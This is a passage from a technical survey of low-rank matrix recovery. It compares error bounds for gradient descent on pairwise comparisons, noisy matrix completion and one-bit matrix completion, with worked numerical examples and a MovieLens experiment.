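|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 65 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| 60,000 | 300 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 600,000 | 3,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 10 million | 50,000 | 0.0006 | 0.02 |

A typical error of 0.68 is large compared with the gap of 1 in the film example. It could change an estimated choice probability from 0.73 to 0.58 or 0.84. Reaching a squared error of 0.01 takes about 600,000 answers, or 3,000 from each person. The larger simulation would also need about 3,000 answers per person for this accuracy, because the number of unknowns grows in proportion to the number of people.

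The low-rank assumption still reduces the number of answers needed from each person by a factor of 40, because the learner shares features across people. Without it, the learner would have to estimate 299 parameters separately for each of the 200 people, and would need about 120,000 answers from each to reach the same squared error of 0.01.

The formula is a best case because it assumes that the algorithm finds the right minimum, that the sample is large enough for the loss to look quadratic near the truth, and that every choice is close to even. More predictable choices carry less information about the size of the gap. With little data, an estimator that pulls all gaps towards zero can have a smaller error than maximum likelihood, so the formula is not a limit on every possible method.

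That qualification matters for the simulated table. If the random matrix behind it had entries of variance 1, its three singular values would be about 30 and the average squared gap only about 0.09. A learner that ignored the data and rated all films equally would then have a squared error of 0.09, well below the 0.46 that the formula gives for 13,000 answers. So 13,000 random answers are too few for accurate recovery of this table, or even for the large-sample theory to apply.

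The curvature calculation supports the same conclusion. Under the same assumption, the curvature of the noiseless loss is at most about 0.00025, while ‖W‖ is about 0.0008 for 13,000 answers, by a standard estimate for random matrices. The two become equal at about 130,000 answers. Even with τ at its most favourable value of 1, the floor would fit inside the theorem's warm-start region only with at least about 10 million answers, which is slightly more than the number of distinct questions.

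These numbers depend heavily on how strong people's preferences are. In the simulated table a typical gap is about 0.3, so most choices are nearly coin flips. If typical gaps were around 1, a squared error of 0.1 would be good enough for many purposes, and 60,000 answers might achieve it. This dependence doesn't appear when probabilities are observed exactly, because a probability of 0.57 determines its gap as precisely as 0.73 does.

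### A general theorem for noisy low-rank problems

Cui and Xu (2026), in *Convexity in Disguise*, prove a result of the kind sketched above for a broad class of low-rank problems. Their algorithm is simpler than that of Sankagiri and colleagues. It is plain gradient descent on U and V, with no balancing penalty, limit on row lengths or centring. They describe their theorem as the first convergence guarantee for this algorithm when the low-rank matrix is rectangular and the data are noisy.

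For an n × q table, the basic version of the theorem has four conditions.

- Near the truth, the loss has curvature between α and β in every direction in which the features can change the table.
- The expected gradient changes smoothly as the features change.
- The starting guess is close to the truth and nearly balanced between U and V.
- The noise is small enough that Δ₂/(ασ_min) ≤ c₀ε.

The last condition requires the floor to lie inside the local region. Here Δ₂ is a bound on the largest singular value of the gradient noise, divided by √(nq), throughout the neighbourhood. σ_min is the smallest nonzero singular value of the true table, also divided by √(nq), and ε is the relative radius of the neighbourhood in which the first two conditions hold.

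Under these conditions, the distance from the truth after t steps, relative to the size of the true features, is at most

ρᵗφ + C Δ₂/(ασ_min),

where φ limits the error of the starting guess. The first term is the optimisation error, which shrinks exponentially, and the second is the floor. The rate is ρ = 1 − α/(40(α + β)κ). If α = β and κ = 1.1, the squared optimisation error halves in about 30 steps, compared with about 12 million under the noiseless guarantee of Sankagiri and colleagues. However, Cui and Xu leave the constants C and c₀ unspecified, so their theorem gives no numerical sample size.

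The proof shows why the balancing penalty is often unnecessary. Measuring an estimate's error starts with transforming its features to match the true ones as closely as possible. After this alignment, certain products of the estimated and true features satisfy an exact identity. Cui and Xu construct another penalty for violating this identity. Its gradient is zero at every aligned estimate, so adding it does not change the algorithm's path, but it makes the loss strongly convex near the truth. Computing this penalty would require the true features, but the algorithm never has to compute it because it appears only in the proof.

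The loss on noisy data has its minimum a short distance from the truth. Cui and Xu first bound that distance, then show that gradient descent converges exponentially to the minimum. The algorithm therefore settles on the answer that best fits the noisy data, rather than hovering at random around the truth, and the error floor is the distance between that answer and the truth.

One of their two main examples has yes-or-no data. Each cell of the table contains an independent 1 or 0, and the probability of a 1 is the logistic function of a known constant plus the cell's hidden value. In a film survey, this would mean asking every person a yes-or-no question about every film. With the other quantities fixed, the squared floor is of order 1/min(n, q). This agrees with the sketch for comparisons, since there are nq answers and r(n + q)/(nq) is of the same order for fixed rank.

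If all the hidden values lie between −1 and 1 and the known constant is zero, then α is about 0.034 and β is 1. With κ = 1.1, the distance to the minimum would halve about every 930 steps. The rate is slower because the slope of the logistic curve varies across the table.

The guarantee for yes-or-no data also relies on an assumption about initialisation. For each row and each column, the proof needs an alternative starting guess that does not depend on the random answers in that row or column. Each guess comes from an imaginary dataset in which the true probabilities replace those answers. All these guesses must be close to the actual starting guess. The proof uses this *leave-one-out* argument to show that no single person or film has much influence on the algorithm's path. Like the noiseless theorem for comparisons, Cui and Xu's result assumes a warm start without providing one, and they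 leave the construction of suitable starting guesses to future work.

### Why comparisons fall outside the theorem

Cui and Xu do not discuss pairwise comparisons, which violate their conditions as stated. One violation is easy to fix. Shift invariance leaves the loss with no curvature in some directions, so α cannot be positive unless the options' features are centred. If the features sum to zero at the start, plain gradient descent keeps them centred without an extra operation, because each comparison changes the two options' features by equal and opposite amounts.

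A second difficulty is that the basic version of the theorem requires curvature throughout the neighbourhood where the *total* error is small, and a small total error can still include a large error for one person. Sankagiri and colleagues prevent this by limiting row lengths. Cui and Xu recognise the problem in their yes-or-no example and use a stricter version of the theorem, which controls the error of every row separately.

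The stricter version adds conditions that suit data about single cells. One of them implies that changes to two different films' features contribute separately to the curvature. This is true when each answer concerns one film, but not for comparisons, where each answer depends on both films.

Another condition limits the sum of the absolute noise in each row, so positive and negative errors cannot cancel. Suppose each person compares mostly different films. With the loss scaled to match the theorem, the average absolute noise in a row is about the average of 2p(1 − p), while α is no larger than the smallest p(1 − p). The condition would then require σ_min to be at least 8, compared with about 0.12 in the smaller simulation. Utilities that large would include gaps of more than 10, for which p(1 − p) is below 0.00005, so α would also be below 0.00005 and the condition would still fail. More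 data do not help until people have judged the same films many times.

Cui and Xu use the leave-one-out argument to avoid this last condition in their yes-or-no example. A proof for comparisons would probably need a version of that argument in which removing one film also affects the answers about every film compared with it. These obstacles are not evidence that the algorithm itself fails on comparisons. The curvature estimates of Sankagiri and colleagues and the Bernstein bound on W already supply parts of a proof.

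### The closest results for comparisons

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a proof that gradient descent on the features of people and options recovers a general low-rank utility table from random binary comparisons. Two papers from 2025 come close in different ways.

Fan, Kwon and Zhu (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences*, study random comparisons by people with different tastes, but their estimator solves a convex problem over the table of choice probabilities. They use gradient descent on two thin matrices only in the proof, where it starts at the true values. They avoid the likelihood because their proof requires the gradient of the loss to stay close to the row and column patterns of the current estimate. With squared error on the probabilities, the fitted values have those patterns by construction. With the likelihood,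 the logistic function turns the low-rank table of utility gaps into a table with different patterns and usually a higher rank.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) analyses gradient descent on the likelihood of random binary answers. In its model, all annotators share one reward function, but some follow it more reliably than others. The utility gap between two chatbot answers is their difference in reward multiplied by the annotator's reliability. This reliability can be negative for someone who tends to prefer worse answers. Both the reward and the reliability are weighted sums of known features, and the algorithm learns the two sets of weights by updating them in turn.

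Since the model multiplies unknown weights together, its loss is nonconvex for the same reason as in the low-rank problem. From a close enough starting guess, and with limited interaction between the two sets of weights, the squared error after T steps is at most

ρᵀb² + c ln(1/δ)/((1 − ρ)n),

with probability at least 1 − δ − 1/n. Here n is the number of comparisons, b limits the error of the starting guess, and ρ is below 1. The second term is an error floor that halves when the number of comparisons doubles. Liu and colleagues also prove that, as the sample and the number of steps grow together, the estimates have the accuracy that classical large-sample theory gives for maximum likelihood. The worked example above assumes the same accuracy for the low-rank problem, where nobody has proved it for this algorithm.

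The main difference is that the number of unknowns in this reward model stays fixed however many annotators take part, because known characteristics such as age determine their reliability. In the low-rank problem, every new person adds r unknowns, and the options' features are unknown too.

Even with few unknowns, random answers are not very informative. In one simulation with five weights, whose true values lay between 1/4 and 1/2, the 95 per cent confidence intervals had an average width of 2.5 after 200 comparisons and 1.3 after 600. The intervals contained the true value about 95 per cent of the time, but most were too wide to show whether a weight was positive or negative.

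## How matrix completion went from exact entries to entries with added noise

Sankagiri and colleagues point out that research on matrix completion also began with noiseless data. They cite two pairs of papers. In each pair, the first paper analyses a method on exact entries and the second analyses it on noisy ones. The second paper followed after ten months in one pair and after five in the other, which suggests that moving from noiseless to noisy comparisons might be routine.

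In matrix completion, each observation is a number from one cell of a table, such as one viewer's rating of one film. Suppose the true table M is n × n with rank r, and the learner observes m of its entries, a fraction p = m/n². With noise, the learner sees M_ij + Z_ij for each observed entry, where Z_ij is the noise.

### Recovering exact entries

The natural approach is to look for the table of lowest rank that agrees with the observed entries, but every known exact algorithm for this is far too slow for large tables. Candès and Recht (2008), in *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization*, studied a convex substitute:

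minimise ‖X‖_* subject to X_ij = M_ij for every observed entry (i, j).

Here ‖X‖_* is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of X. The rank is the number of singular values that are nonzero. Suppose every entry in a three-by-three table is 1, and the bottom-right entry is hidden. Filling the gap with 0, 1 or 2 gives a nuclear norm of 3.46, 3 or 4, respectively. The norm is smallest at the true value, 1, which is also the only value that gives the table rank one.

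Candès and Recht proved that M is very probably the only solution if it is incoherent and the learner observes a large enough random sample of its entries. For small ranks, on the order of n^(6/5) r log n entries are enough. *The Power of Convex Relaxation* (Candès and Tao, 2009) reduced this to nr times a power of log n. A table of rank r has r(2n − r) free parameters, so the required number of entries could not be reduced much further.

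The proof relies on a *dual certificate*, a matrix Λ whose existence rules out every other solution. Any change H to the table splits into a part H_T, which adjusts the hidden features that M already has, and a part H_⊥, which adds new row and column patterns.

- It is zero in every unobserved cell.
- Its T part equals M with all r nonzero singular values replaced by 1.
- The largest singular value of its ⊥ part, c, is below 1.

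In the three-by-three example, one certificate has 1/4 in the four top-left cells, 1/2 in the other four observed cells and 0 in the hidden cell. Its T part is 1/3 in every cell, and c is 1/2.

Any rival table that matches the data differs from M by some H that is zero in every observed cell. The certificate then implies that

‖M + H‖_* ≥ ‖M‖_* + (1 − c)‖H_⊥‖_*.

Any other candidate matrix that adds a new pattern therefore has a larger nuclear norm than M and cannot be the solution. In the example, the inequality implies that changing the hidden entry by 1 raises the nuclear norm by at least 1/3. The actual increases are 0.46 and 1.

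The remaining alternatives only adjust existing features. Candès and Recht ruled them out by showing that the observed cells contain at least a fraction p/2 of the total squared size of any such adjustment. An adjustment that is zero in every observed cell must therefore be zero everywhere.

### Allowing a tolerance

With noisy entries, the exact program no longer works, because M itself violates the constraints. If the learner observed every cell, the program would simply return the noisy table. Candès and Plan (2009), in *Matrix Completion with Noise*, relaxed the constraints to a tolerance δ:

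minimise ‖X‖_* subject to ‖X − Y‖_obs ≤ δ,

where Y contains the noisy entries and ‖·‖_obs is the square root of the sum of squares over the observed cells. The noise can take any form, provided that its own size, measured in the same way, is at most δ. Under the conditions that guarantee exact recovery without noise, the solution M̂ satisfies

‖M̂ − M‖_F ≤ 4√((2 + p)n/p) δ + 2δ,

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of squares over the whole table. The error is at most proportional to the noise, and it is zero when δ is zero.

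The proof reuses the certificate from the noiseless case. The error H = M̂ − M is split into H_obs in the observed cells and H_miss in the others.

1. M satisfies the relaxed constraint, so the solution's nuclear norm is no larger than that of M.
2. M and M̂ are both within δ of the data, so ‖H_obs‖_F is at most 2δ.
3. H_miss is zero in the observed cells, so the certificate applies to it. With c at most 1/2, any new patterns in H_miss raise the nuclear norm by at least half of their own nuclear norm. Only H_obs can offset this rise, so the nuclear norm of the new patterns is at most 2‖H_obs‖_*.
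4. The nuclear norm of an n × n matrix is at most √n times its Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F, so the new patterns have size at most 4√n δ.
5. The two parts of H_miss cancel in the observed cells. Since those cells reveal a fraction p/2 of any change to existing features, the T part is at most √(2/p) times as large as the ⊥ part.

Adding the pieces gives the bound. Any improvement in the conditions for noiseless recovery automatically improves the noisy theorem. A similar result for comparisons would extend the theorem of Sankagiri and colleagues to binary answers with almost no new work.

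However, the bound is very loose. In one of Candès and Plan's simulations, M was a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank 2, and the learner observed 20 per cent of its entries with independent normal noise of standard deviation σ = 1. The entries of M were typically about 0.9 in size, so guessing zero everywhere would give a root-mean-square error of about 0.9 per entry. A penalised version of the program recovered M with an error of 0.24. Even observing all million entries with this noise and using them unchanged would give an error of 1. The theorem guarantees only that the error is below about 189.

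For random noise, δ is about σ√m, so observing more entries cannot bring the guaranteed upper bound on the error per entry below 5.6σ√n.

### Worst-case and random noise

The bound is loose partly because δ limits only the total size of the noise, so the theorem has to hold even if an adversary arranges the noise to do as much damage as possible.

Suppose the adversary adds 1 to each of the 200,000 observed entries in the example. This noise has size √200,000, or about 447. The data now look exactly like a sample from the table M + 1, which also has low rank, so no method can tell which table is the true one. Independent random noise with standard deviation 1 has the same total size, but it is positive in some cells and negative in others, with no strong row or column pattern for a low-rank fit to follow.

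The *operator norm* of a matrix, its largest singular value, measures this difference. If we fill the observed cells with the noise and the other cells with zeros, the operator norm is about 200 for the adversary's pattern and 28 for random noise.

Candès and Plan also calculated the error of an oracle that is given the row and column patterns of M and estimates only their weights by least squares. In the example, the oracle fits 3,996 numbers to 200,000 observations. Its error per entry is about 1 under the worst disturbance of the permitted size. Under random noise, its error is √(3,996/200,000), or about 0.14, and the simulated error of 0.24 was less than twice that.

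The adversary therefore explains only part of the gap between 189 and 0.14. Most of the gap comes from the factor √n in step 4 of the proof, which Candès and Plan acknowledge losing relative to the oracle. The nuclear norm of an n × n matrix is √n times its Frobenius norm only if the matrix has n equally strong patterns. For a matrix of rank 4, it is at most twice the Frobenius norm.

A worst-case theorem is still useful because real disturbances are not always random. Candès and Plan tested their method on a table of one year's daily temperatures at 1,472 weather stations, which is only approximately low rank. The part that a rank-2 table cannot represent acts as noise, but it has structure. The method recovered the table from 30 per cent of its entries with a relative error of 17 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for the best rank-2 approximation.

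### Descent on the features, with and without noise

The other pair of papers uses two thin feature matrices, as Sankagiri and colleagues do. In *Matrix Completion from a Few Entries*, Keshavan, Montanari and Oh (2009) compute a starting guess from exact entries by spectral initialisation, then improve it by gradient descent. Before the singular value decomposition, they set to zero any row or column with more than twice the average number of observed entries. They do this *trimming* because a very full row can create a large singular value that has nothing to do with the hidden entries. The gradient descent uses all the observed entries, including the trimmed ones.

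They proved that the starting guess has a mean squared error per entry of at most a constant times M_max² nr/m, where M_max is the largest absolute value of any entry of M. If M is incoherent and its nonzero singular values are of similar size, the descent then recovers M exactly from on the order of nr max(r, log n) sampled entries.

Keshavan, Montanari and Oh (2009), in *Matrix Completion from Noisy Entries*, analysed the same algorithm on noisy data. Let Z_obs be the noise in the observed cells, with zeros elsewhere. Their theorem bounds the root-mean-square error per entry by

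C κ² (n√r/m) ‖Z_obs‖_op,

where C is an unspecified constant, κ = σ₁/σ_r as before, and ‖·‖_op is the operator norm. The bound holds only if it is smaller than the smallest nonzero singular value of M divided by n. Otherwise the noise could swamp the weakest pattern.

The proof adds one term to the noiseless argument. The algorithm minimises half the sum of squared differences between the fitted and observed entries. With noise, this loss equals the noiseless loss plus a constant, minus the sum over observed entries of the noise times the error of the fit. The fit and M both have rank r, so the error has rank at most 2r, and this last sum is at most √(2r) ‖Z_obs‖_op times the Frobenius norm of the error. The rank bound replaces the √n in Candès and Plan's proof with √(2r). In the example, this reduces the factor from 32 to 2.

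Suppose the noiseless loss rises by at least ad² at distance d from the truth, and the noise can lower it by at most bd. The noisy loss can then be below its value at the truth only if d is less than b/a. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, any point in the neighbourhood that fits better than the truth lies within 0.1 of it. This bound has the same form as the error floor for comparisons. A similar bound on the gradient shows that the descent stops within a distance of this order.

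The theorem covers any noise matrix, random or adversarial, and its error bound depends on the noise only through the operator norm. For independent noise with standard deviation σ, this norm is of order σ√(m/n), so the error is of order σ√(nr/m) when κ is bounded, which matches the oracle's rate. For arbitrary noise with entries up to z, the norm can be of order zm/n, which makes the bound of order z√r regardless of sample size. In simulations on 600 × 600 tables with random noise and small ranks, the algorithm's error was indistinguishable from the oracle's after about ten iterations.

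Keshavan and colleagues also proved that the starting guess is good enough when computed from noisy entries, so they do not need to assume a warm start. Missing entries and noise both add error to the guess, but the theorem's conditions keep both errors small.

### Closing the gap for convex programs

The convex program performed much better in simulations than its theory could explain. Later papers studied it with a penalty in place of the tolerance:

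minimise ½ × (sum of squared errors on the observed entries) + λ‖X‖_*.

A larger λ gives more weight to a small nuclear norm and less to fitting the data. Davenport and Romberg (2016) explain in *An overview of low-rank matrix recovery from incomplete observations* that the solution approaches that of the exact-match program as λ goes to zero.

Negahban and Wainwright (2010), in *Restricted strong convexity and weighted matrix completion*, added a limit on the size of the entries. They measured *spikiness* by dividing a table's largest entry by its root-mean-square entry. They proved that if an error is neither too spiky nor too far from low rank, its average square over a random sample of cells is at least 1/256 of its average square over the whole table. This lower bound on curvature replaces the certificate. The noise determines how large λ must be: at least twice the operator norm of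 the suitably scaled noise matrix. Their results also cover tables that are only approximately low rank, and samples that favour some rows and columns.

Up to logarithmic factors, their error rate is max(σ, M_max)√(nr/m). This matches the oracle's rate when the noise is at least as large as the largest entry. Below that level, reducing the noise further doesn't improve the rate, so it stays above zero even for exact data.

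The spikiness condition cannot guarantee exact recovery, even from noiseless entries, because it allows some tables that incoherence excludes. For example, a large table in which every entry is 1 except for a single 2 has rank 2 and a spikiness of about 2, so it satisfies the condition. But a learner that doesn't observe the 2 has no way to recover it.

Vladimir Koltchinskii, Karim Lounici and Alexandre Tsybakov analysed a simpler estimator in 2011. It puts zeros in the missing cells, scales up the table and soft-thresholds its singular values, which means subtracting a fixed amount from each and setting any negative results to zero. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2019) report in *Noisy Matrix Completion* that this estimator has the best possible worst-case error rate for low-rank tables with bounded entries, but that its guarantee has the same floor as Negahban and Wainwright's. The estimator's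 actual error also has a floor, because the zeros in the missing cells act as noise that remains however small the added noise is. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, its error stopped falling as the added noise shrank. The error of Negahban and Wainwright's estimator kept falling, so the bound on it was loose.

Chen and colleagues proved that the penalised program reaches the oracle's rate without an extra limit on the entries if the rank and κ are bounded and the table is incoherent. Their proof connects the convex program with descent on the features. The nuclear norm of a table equals the smallest value of (‖U‖_F² + ‖V‖_F²)/2 over all ways of writing the table as UVᵀ, so the penalised program has a nonconvex counterpart that fits U and V directly and penalises their squared entries. In one simulation with 1,000 × 1,000 tables of rank 5, the relative distance between the two programs'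 solutions was typically below 10⁻⁷, far smaller than the error of either.

To prove that the solutions are close, Chen and colleagues construct a new certificate. With exact data, a proof can build the certificate around M, because M should be the solution. Noise changes the solution in a complicated way, so they instead build the certificate from a point where descent on the features has almost stopped. The differences between the data and the fit at this point, divided by λ, have almost exactly the T part that a certificate needs. Their ⊥ part has an operator norm below 1 if the point is close to M and λ is large enough compared with the operator norm of the noise. The convex solution must then lie very close to this point, so the accuracy already proved for descent applies to it too.

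This argument also limits the error in each entry. An error of 0.24 per entry over a million entries gives a total squared error of 57,600, which could in principle come from one entry that is wrong by 240. Chen and colleagues rule this out. If the rank, κ and the incoherence are bounded, their limit on the largest error is greater than their limit on the typical error by a factor of order √(log n).

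The table compares the results for Candès and Plan's example, a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank 2 with 200,000 observed entries. The largest entry of such a matrix is roughly 8. The two rows marked "rate" leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so only their order of magnitude and their dependence on the noise are meaningful.

| Root-mean-square error per entry | Noise σ = 1 | Noise σ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
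| Guessing zero everywhere | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Bound of Candès and Plan | 189 | 1.9 |
| Rate of Negahban and Wainwright | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Rate of Keshavan and colleagues and Chen and colleagues | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Oracle | 0.14 | 0.0014 |
| Simulation by Candès and Plan | 0.24 | not reported |

Even when the noise is about a hundredth of a typical entry, Candès and Plan's bound is worse than guessing zero.

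### Putting a binary answer into these bounds

A random binary answer is also an exact value, the choice probability, plus noise. In the most favorable case for Candès and Plan's theorem, each answer is a yes or no about a single cell, as in one-bit matrix completion, and the table of probabilities itself has low rank and satisfies the theorem's other conditions. The theorem then applies directly. If most probabilities are near one half, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.5.

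For the 1,000 × 1,000 table with 200,000 answers, the theorem guarantees that the typical error in a probability is below about 95, whereas guessing one half everywhere is never wrong by more than 0.5. With one answer in every cell, the bound rises slightly, to about 110. To lower the bound to 0.5 with the original 200,000 cells, the learner would have to average about 36,000 independent answers in each cell.

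This failure is specific to the worst-case bound. The sharper rate, σ√(nr/m), gives 0.05 before constants, which would be informative. A theorem can also be useful when the noise is large. Chen and colleagues allow the noise in each observation to be much larger than the largest entry of the table, provided that each row has enough observations.

In the additive model, better measurements reduce σ, and exact recovery is the limit as σ goes to zero. Sampling noise in a choice model cannot be reduced this way, because it is determined by the utility gap z. A small error ε in a probability corresponds to an error of about ε/g′(z) in the gap, where g′ is the slope of the link function. On this scale, the sampling noise in a single answer under the logistic model has a standard deviation of 2.3 when the gap is 1 and 4.7 when the gap is 3, and it is always at least 1.5 times the gap. Accuracy therefore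 has to come from pooling many answers, and a theorem that only guarantees an error proportional to the noise is of little use.

The link function causes another problem because the utilities have low rank, but the noise is added to the probabilities. Suppose one person has utility gaps of 1 and 2 on two questions, and another has gaps of 2 and 4 on the same questions. These gaps form a table of rank one, but the corresponding probabilities (0.73 and 0.88 for the first person, 0.88 and 0.98 for the second) form a table of rank two. A learner can't recover the gaps by inverting the link on each answer, because an answer of 1 would give an infinite gap.

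When all the gaps are small, the logistic curve is almost straight and this problem nearly disappears. If w is the answer (0 or 1), 4(w − ½) is approximately the gap plus noise with a standard deviation of 2. In the simulated tables of Sankagiri and colleagues, where a typical gap is about 0.3, the noise would be about seven times the signal. The additive model is a reasonable approximation, but only in the high-noise range, where Candès and Plan's theorem is weakest.

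Chen and colleagues also assume that the noise has the same distribution in every cell, and Negahban and Wainwright assume that it is symmetric. Sampling noise satisfies neither assumption, but this matters less because the noise is bounded and averages to zero, which is enough to control the operator norm of a matrix of independent errors.

Step 3 of Candès and Plan's proof separates the error into observed and missing cells, but a comparison never reveals the value of a single cell, and this difference affects the certificate. Candès and Recht expected their results to extend beyond single entries to other measurements from an orthonormal set, which roughly means that the measurements do not overlap. Comparisons can overlap, because two of them can share a film.

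Keshavan and colleagues' argument carries over to comparisons more easily, because it requires only curvature near the truth and a bound on the operator norm of the noise matrix. Both are already available for comparisons. The main thing still missing is a starting guess, which they could compute from the noisy entries.

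## Recovering a matrix from yes-or-no answers, and the part randomness plays

One-bit matrix completion needed its own theory because the bounds for additive noise suit yes-or-no answers poorly. One counterintuitive result of that theory is that a learner can recover the hidden numbers from answers with some randomness, but not from perfectly consistent ones.

### The observation model

Davenport, Plan and colleagues (2012), in *1-Bit Matrix Completion*, gave the first accuracy guarantees for recovering the numbers behind such answers under a model of this kind. The hidden table M has d₁ rows and d₂ columns. A random sample includes each cell with equal probability, n cells on average, and each sampled cell yields one answer:

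Y_ij = +1 (yes) with probability f(M_ij), and −1 (no) otherwise.

Here f is the link function. In a film survey, the question might be "Do you like this film?", and M_ij would be how far above or below neutral viewer i rates film j.

The same data arise if each answer is the sign of M_ij + Z_ij, where Z_ij is random noise. The two descriptions match when f(x) is the probability that Z is at least −x. Logistic noise gives the logistic link, and normal noise with standard deviation σ gives the Thurstone–Mosteller link, stretched horizontally by a factor of σ. With standard logistic noise, an entry of 1 produces a yes whenever Z is at least −1, which happens 73 per cent of the time. The size of the noise therefore determines the steepness of the link. As the noise shrinks, the link approaches a step from 0 to 1 at zero.

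### What perfectly consistent answers leave out

Davenport and colleagues show that a table M cannot be recovered from noiseless yes-or-no answers, even when every cell is visible and M has rank one, so that M = uvᵀ.

For two viewers and two films, u = (1, 4) and v = (2, −1) give a table with rows (2, −1) and (8, −4), while u = (4, 1) and v = (1, −2) give one with rows (4, −8) and (1, −2). In both tables, each viewer says yes to the first film and no to the second. But the second viewer's feelings about the first film are four times as strong as the first viewer's in the first table, and a quarter as strong in the second. Knowing the overall size of the table wouldn't help, because the squared entries add up to 85 in both.

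The sign of u_i v_j depends only on the signs of u_i and v_j, so any two rank-one tables whose factors have the same signs (and no zeros) give identical answers in every cell. For a 1,000 × 1,000 table, the signs of the 2,000 numbers in u and v determine all million answers, and reversing all 2,000 signs leaves the answers unchanged. The million answers therefore contain at most 1,999 bits, one for each free parameter in the table.

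Tables of higher rank have more varied sign patterns, which rule out more alternatives. But multiplying any row by a positive number changes neither the signs nor the rank, so consistent answers never show how strongly one person feels compared with another.

### How noise reveals magnitudes

When answers are random, the frequency of yes depends on the hidden value. Suppose 1,000 cells all have the same value, and the noise is normal with a standard deviation σ that the learner knows. The table shows the expected number of yes answers if the value is 1 or 2, and the standard error of the estimate if the value is 1.

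| Noise σ | Expected yes answers if the value is 1 | Expected yes answers if the value is 2 | Standard error if the value is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | no estimate possible |
| 0.25 | 999.97 | 1,000 | usually no estimate possible |
| 0.5 | 977 | 999.97 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 841 | 977 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 579 | 655 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 540 | 579 | 0.40 |

At σ = 0.25, there is about a 97 per cent chance that all 1,000 answers will be yes, and the learner can then conclude only that the value is well above zero. At σ = 10, the answers are nearly coin tosses, and chance variation hides most of the difference between values of 1 and 2. The most informative noise for a value of 1 has a standard deviation of about 0.6.

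In a real table, the values differ from cell to cell and each cell gives at most one answer, so the learner never sees a frequency for any single cell. Low rank makes up for this because the learner can estimate the few features of each viewer and each film from many cells.

Davenport and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. They generated 500 × 500 tables of rank one with a largest entry of 1, added normal noise, and kept the signs of 15 per cent of the entries. The error was large when σ was very small, fell at moderate noise levels, and rose again when σ was large.

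### The estimator and its error bound

The estimator is the maximum-likelihood table X, subject to two limits:

‖X‖_* ≤ α√(r d₁d₂) and |X_ij| ≤ α for every entry.

The first limit bounds the nuclear norm, and the second caps the entries at α, a number the user must choose. Every table of rank r with entries no larger than α satisfies the nuclear norm limit, and so do many tables that are only close to low rank. For the logistic and normal links, the problem is convex, so a standard algorithm can solve it without a good starting guess.

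Two constants describe the link function f on the interval from −α to α. The steepness L is the largest value of |f′|/(f(1 − f)). The flatness β is the largest value of f(1 − f)/(f′)², a ratio equal to the reciprocal of the information one answer gives about its entry. For the logistic link, L is 1 and β = (1 + e^α)²/e^α, so β is about 4 when α is close to 0, 5.1 when α is 1, 22 when α is 3 and 22,000 when α is 10.

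If n is at least (d₁ + d₂) log(d₁d₂), then with high probability

mean squared error per entry ≤ C αLβ √(r(d₁ + d₂)/n),

where C is an unspecified constant. The bound holds even if the learner sees one answer from every cell and no cell twice.

Halving this bound takes four times as many answers, whereas the sketch for gradient descent on comparisons suggested that twice as many would be enough. The rate is slower because the bound also covers tables that are only approximately low rank. Davenport and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better on this larger class. For any algorithm, some table in the class produces an error of at least a constant times α√β √(r max(d₁, d₂)/n), with β measured over a slightly narrower range. If α stays fixed, the upper and lower bounds differ only by a constant factor. Davenport and colleagues leave open whether exact low rank allows a faster rate.

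The flatness β also appears in the lower bound, so the dependence on it isn't just a weakness of the proof. With the logistic link, the lower bound grows exponentially with α, because the answers for large entries are almost the same as they would be without noise. For normal noise and α = 1, the upper bound is proportional to (1 + σ)e^(1/(2σ²)). This factor is about 3,700 at σ = 0.25, 3.3 at σ = 1 and 11 at σ = 10, so this bound is also lowest at moderate noise.

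Seeing only the sign of M_ij + Z_ij instead of the number itself increases the learner's error by at most a constant factor, provided the largest entry is no more than a fixed multiple of σ. This follows from a lower bound that Davenport and colleagues prove for learners who see the number, which has the same form as the upper bound for signs. The condition matters because a sign becomes less informative as the hidden value moves away from zero. For a single value close to zero, about 1.6 signs are as informative as one noisy number. It takes 2.3 signs when the value equals σ, 7.6 when it is 2σ and almost 1,800 when it is 4σ.

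### Recovering the probabilities instead

A recommender system may need only the probability that a viewer will like a film, which is easier to estimate than the hidden matrix entry. Under the logistic link, entries of 5 and 10 correspond to probabilities of 0.9933 and 0.99995. Mistaking one for the other gives a squared error of 25 in the entry but hardly changes the predicted probability.

Davenport and colleagues measure errors in probabilities by the *squared Hellinger distance*, which for two probabilities p and q is

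(√p − √q)² + (√(1 − p) − √(1 − q))².

For 0.9933 and 0.99995 this is about 0.006. They prove that the average distance over the table is at most a constant times αL√(r(d₁ + d₂)/n). This bound no longer depends on the flatness β or requires a cap on individual entries. A matching lower bound shows that a learner can't do substantially better, even if it knows the entries are bounded. The result covers the logistic link, but the normal link still needs a cap because its L grows without limit.

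In the simulations, removing the cap made little difference even to recovery of the table itself. Removing it also makes the computation much simpler, so they suggest leaving the cap out in practice.

### An experiment with film ratings

The MovieLens 100k dataset contains 100,000 ratings of about 1,700 films by about 1,000 people, on a scale from 1 to 5. Davenport and colleagues replaced each rating with a yes if it was above the overall average of about 3.5 and a no otherwise. They fitted the logistic model to 95,000 of these answers and used it to predict the other 5,000. For comparison, they ran a standard matrix completion method on the original ratings and checked whether each predicted rating was above or below the average prediction.

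| True rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions from yes-or-no data | 79% | 73% | 58% | 75% | 89% | 73% |
| Correct predictions from full ratings | 64% | 56% | 44% | 65% | 75% | 60% |

The one-bit method did better at every rating, although it used less information. This is probably because the standard method fits each rating as a number. A viewer who loves a film can give it no more than 5, and the method counts a prediction of 7 as an error of 2. The logistic model lets the hidden value be as large as the other data suggest.

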